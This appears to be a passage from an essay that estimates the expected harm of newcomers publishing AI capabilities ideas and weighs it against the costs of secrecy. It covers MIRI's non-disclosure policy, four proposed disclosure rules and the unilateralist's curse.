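Few newcomers' experiments would justify numbers this high. Under the earlier assumptions, a good result in one careful experiment raises an idea's chance of working from 5 percent to only about 22 percent, and even a respected researcher's support brought uptake to only 27 percent. With those figures, the effect is about four hours. The chance that the idea is new should also fall after a good result, because labs are more likely to have found the ideas that work. The 0.75-day figure therefore applies to an unusually strong result, such as one that holds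 at several model sizes against a well-tuned standard method and that other people have reproduced.

A thousand untested posts, each with a different idea, would have a total effect of 3 days. Posts that repeat an idea would add less, because a lab can learn it only once.

These figures measure how many days sooner a lab gets a single idea, which is different from how many days sooner AI becomes dangerous. Anthropic recently decided to delay the main training of its next model by six weeks while continuing its other research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in his forecasting group's model, this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. If holding back a whole model for six weeks has so little effect, a month's head start on one training trick should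 have far less.

Recurring delays have more effect. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to study a rule requiring companies to wait 14 days before using each new AI model in their own research. They found that the rule would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 37 days. By the same reasoning, the formula may understate the harm from an idea that speeds up AI research itself, because the idea would help with every later model.

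### Changing the assumptions

| Assumption | Expected effect |
|---|---|
| Untested post, as above | 4 minutes |
| The idea is certain to be new | 43 minutes |
| The idea is certain to work | 1.4 hours |
| A lab is certain to use it if it works | 3.6 hours |
| Labs would otherwise take five years to find it | 4.4 hours |
| Strong results and code, as above | 18 hours |
| Strong results and code, and labs would otherwise take five years | 46 days |

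Raising any one of the probabilities to 1 would not change the conclusion about an untested post. The time brought forward has no maximum, but it would have to be about 27 years for the expected effect to reach one day.

The conclusion changes when several inputs are high together. A strong test raises two of them, and the most important remaining input is then how much sooner labs get the idea than they otherwise would have. A tested idea deserves real caution if labs would have missed it for years, but it is a minor concern if they would have found it next month. The chance that the idea is new matters less than newcomers tend to think, because going from one in ten to certainty multiplies the effect only by ten.

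The recent speed of AI research makes little difference to how cautious a newcomer should be. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by METR, which measures what AI models can do, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. At that pace, a lab might find an idea by itself in 15 days instead of 30, so disclosing the idea would save half as much time. But the lab would make twice as much progress in each of those days, so the harm from disclosing it would be about the same.

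### What silence costs

Newcomers who keep their ideas to themselves don't find out which ones are bad. If someone thinks of 20 capabilities ideas over a few years, each with a 1 percent chance of working, there is an 82 percent chance that none of them works. But if they keep all 20 secret, they may come to feel that dangerous ideas are easy to find and that they have a talent for finding them.

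Millidge thinks social incentives make this worse. Someone who claims to have a dangerous idea looks clever and responsible, and nobody can check the claim because the idea is secret. He compared this to a party of socialist intellectuals who all say they have billion-dollar business ideas but are too principled to start the companies. Some might be right, but nobody has much reason to believe any particular one.

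Not publishing also makes it harder for people to start working in the field. One LessWrong commenter asked how researchers are supposed to establish themselves if they don't publish their findings. An experienced researcher can point to earlier work, but a newcomer who publishes nothing has only enthusiasm to show a potential employer or mentor.

A rough calculation can put these downsides on the same scale as the harm. Suppose that one day of faster AI progress is as bad as losing a day's work from each of 1,000 safety researchers. If giving a lab an idea one day sooner counted as a full day of faster progress, the harm from an untested post would equal 0.003 × 1,000 = 3 lost working days. If it counted as 1 percent of a day, which is more realistic for a typical small improvement, the harm would equal about 15 minutes of lost work.

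Suppose one post in ten gets a reply that saves its author a week on a bad idea. The average saving is then half a working day per post, which is less than 3 days but far more than 15 minutes. For the strong result with code, the loss would be between 7.5 and 750 working days, and a reply on a public forum is unlikely to be worth that much.

Secrecy also slows work on safety. Millidge said that concern about dangerous information sometimes stopped alignment researchers from sharing public machine learning papers, so they knew less about current methods. He also doubted that a small trusted group could replace open discussion, because the group would soon have too many ideas to review and would be unlikely to produce most of the insights the field needs.

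Another LessWrong commenter argued that more than ten times as many people work on AI capabilities as on safety, so if the two groups are equally good at research, moving every safety researcher to capabilities would speed up progress there by less than 10 percent. The commenter compared this with a case in which safety researchers stopped publishing and their work slowed by 50 percent. The argument is weaker if some safety research helps capabilities more than ordinary capabilities research does, as critics believe RLHF did. It also may not apply to a newcomer's pure capabilities idea, because withholding that idea may not slow safety research at all.

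### MIRI's experience with secrecy

In *2018 update our new research directions* (2018), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced that it would keep most of its results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety.

One of MIRI's reasons was that the consequences of a basic insight about intelligence are hard to foresee. It gave two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks rounding errors in a calculation, and discovering it would not make computers any faster. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to developing the machine learning systems that can. MIRI could not tell in advance which of the two its own insights would resemble.

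The other main reason was psychological. MIRI's researchers noticed that they were avoiding whole lines of thought because they hadn't decided whether the results would be safe to share. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. MIRI expected secrecy to make it harder to recruit people, raise money and get scientific feedback, but thought its research would go faster overall.

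Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said in Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) that MIRI's decision to keep research private was useful, if only because it would produce data on the consequences of secrecy. The data turned out to be hard to interpret. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the non-public research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He didn't know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory, and he didn't mention secrecy as a possibility. By 2024, MIRI had made policy and communications its top focus.

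Outsiders can't easily learn from MIRI's failed research. According to *a quick list of some problems in ai alignment as a field*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, nobody really knows what MIRI tried in some areas or which attempts failed. Another group could spend years repeating the same work.

Mowshowitz thinks people around MIRI were wrong to keep their technical ideas so secret in the 2010s. This history is consistent with his view but doesn't prove it, because nobody knows how the same research would have gone in the open. Most newcomers can't get MIRI's main benefit from secrecy, which was that its researchers could speak freely with colleagues. A newcomer who tells no one gets neither private discussion with colleagues nor criticism from outsiders.

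### Four proposed rules

The strictest rule comes from the LessWrong writer who in 2024 urged people to keep nearly all ideas about AI private. The writer thought an idea should be judged only by whether it helps alignment more than it helps capabilities. If it doesn't, it should stay private even if the harm is small, because the overall risk is the sum of many small contributions. The writer applied this rule even to ideas that are already public, because most people are not yet paying attention to them.

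Small harms add up slowly here. A thousand different untested posts give labs a total head start of 3 days, spread over many ideas, while a thousand people who stay silent all lose the chance of feedback. One commenter pointed out that someone unwilling to help capabilities at all can't talk about AI, so everyone has to accept helping a little. The strict rule makes more sense for tested ideas, since a thousand strong results with code would give labs a total head start of about two years. The writer admitted that alignment researchers had no established way to share such work privately.

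Millidge proposed nearly the opposite. He would let people call an idea dangerous only if they had strong evidence that it advances capabilities more than a typical paper at a leading conference, works at scale on real systems, isn't already known in the machine learning field, and has no particular benefit for safety. Almost no newcomer's idea could meet the condition about scale, so in practice newcomers who followed his rule would share their ideas. The worked example supports him for untested posts. But an idea with strong small-scale results and working code would also fail that condition, even though its expected effect is 250 times that of an untested post. By the time anyone had evidence from a very large model, a lab would probably be using the idea.

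A commenter replying to the strict proposal suggested a rule between the two. Someone who finds, for example, a way to get more computation out of the same chips, and confirms it in small or medium-sized experiments, should reconsider publishing it. This rule fits the numbers best because it becomes stricter where the expected effect rises most. The commenter added that people rarely find and verify such a trick by accident. Anyone who goes out of their way to test a capabilities idea should recognise that they are doing capabilities research, and might ask whether they would rather work on safety.

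If capabilities researchers are likely to find and publish an idea anyway before AI becomes powerful enough to transform society, Byrnes thinks it may make sense to work on something else until they do, even if the idea has some value for safety. A newcomer who waits also loses little if the idea is wrong.

Under the formula, however, waiting prevents little harm in these cases. If labs will have the idea next month, publishing it today saves them at most a month. Waiting is still reasonable for an established researcher with plenty of other work, who loses almost nothing by it. A newcomer loses more, because if the idea doesn't work, nobody may ever publish it, and the newcomer could wait for years without learning why.

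| Proposed rule | An untested idea | Strong results and code |
|---|---|---|
| Keep nearly everything private | Stay silent | Stay silent |
| Secrecy only under four conditions | Share | Share, unless it also works at scale |
| Reconsider once a test succeeds | Share | Reconsider |
| Wait if others will find it anyway | Often wait | Often wait |

A sensible default for newcomers is to follow the third rule and ask Byrnes's question after a success. If others would take years to reach the same result, publishing it would bring it forward by years, which is a strong reason to keep it private.

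### When many people have the same idea

Careful people can still publish too much if each of them decides alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of well-meaning people who can each take some action without the others' agreement. Each person estimates whether the action would do good. If even one estimate is too favourable, the action happens, so the most optimistic member decides for everyone.

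In one of their examples, the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. He assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were making the same discovery. At first he vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

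If each of *N* people has a chance *p* of wrongly judging a harmful action to be good, the chance that at least one of them takes it is:

**P = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>**

Suppose the true value of publishing an idea is −1 and people's estimates are typically off by about 1 in either direction. Each person then has a 16 percent chance of thinking publication would do good. With four people, the chance that at least one of them publishes is about 50 percent, and with 20 it is 97 percent.

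The remedy is for each person to require a larger expected benefit before acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how much larger for a case in which good and bad actions are equally common. A person deciding alone should act if they estimate any benefit above zero. If two people can act, each should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and if four can, only if it is above 1. The members of a group could also vote, or each could imagine how the others would vote.

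This model assumes that an action has the same effect whoever takes it. That is roughly true of releasing a dangerous virus, but not of describing an AI idea, because labs would respond very differently to a famous researcher's tested method than to a stranger's suggestion. The curse applies strongly when several people hold the same verified result and any of them could publish the code, but it matters much less for an obscure post that a lab would probably ignore.

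Repetition could still make a lab more likely to use an idea. If 50 people posted the same working idea and each post independently had a 2 percent chance of leading a lab to use it, the chance that a lab used it would be 64 percent. But if 50 newcomers have had an idea, someone at a lab has very likely had it too.

The curse works in the opposite direction when any member of a group can block an action. The most pessimistic member then decides, and the group acts too rarely. A research group in which anyone can stop a discussion by calling an idea dangerous will keep too many ideas secret, even if everyone's judgement is right on average.

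*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to Bostrom and colleagues' paper, cites their concession that the historical record doesn't clearly favour conformity, since much scientific and social progress came from people who defied the majority of their time. But they also suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies discouraged independent action so strongly that a bias towards it may have done some good.

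Their second answer matters for newcomers to alignment, who may already be under social pressure to keep quiet. Nonlinear's digest mentions a survey of people in the effective altruism movement in which a few respondents said that some groups worried far more about dangerous information than experts in the field thought necessary. A newcomer in such a group has less need to correct for the curse, because the group already leans towards silence.

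### When to be more careful

The main reason for a newcomer to be more careful than the default is that their idea has produced good results in a fair comparison. More caution also makes sense if a lab could try the idea in an afternoon, since that removes much of what usually keeps labs from adopting an idea.

The newcomer's circumstances can also matter. Nonlinear's digest includes the argument that a layperson with only public information is unlikely to produce a really powerful hazard, but someone with unusual information might. Newcomers have more reason to think that labs would miss their idea if it draws on unpublished work or on expertise that few AI researchers have, or if it serves a goal that labs are not already pursuing. Labs are also more likely to use an idea if the newcomer has a large audience or a friend at a frontier lab.

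The formula doesn't account for the size of the improvement, so an idea that could make training many times as efficient deserves more caution than one that could improve it by a few percent at most. Ideas that would speed up AI research itself also deserve more caution. But a newcomer should have a specific reason to expect such a large effect.

Someone who decides to be careful has options besides publishing and silence. Nonlinear's digest suggests releasing only part of the information, showing it to a few people, or continuing the work and deciding later. Deciding later is often the best choice after a surprising result, because publishing can't be undone. Hinting publicly at a dangerous secret is usually a poor choice, since visible attempts to hide something can attract attention to it, and a hint without details brings no useful criticism.

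Newcomers can test an idea to find out whether there is anything to worry about, but a successful test also makes the idea easier for a lab to use. Suppose 100 newcomers each run a careful small experiment on a different idea, and only one of the ideas would work at scale. Under the earlier assumptions about how reliable such experiments are, about 84 would get a bad result and could discuss their ideas with very little concern. The other 16 would each have an idea with about a 5 percent chance of working at scale, along with code and measurements that a lab might take seriously. Newcomers should decide before running a test whom they would tell about a good result, and keep the code private until they have the result.
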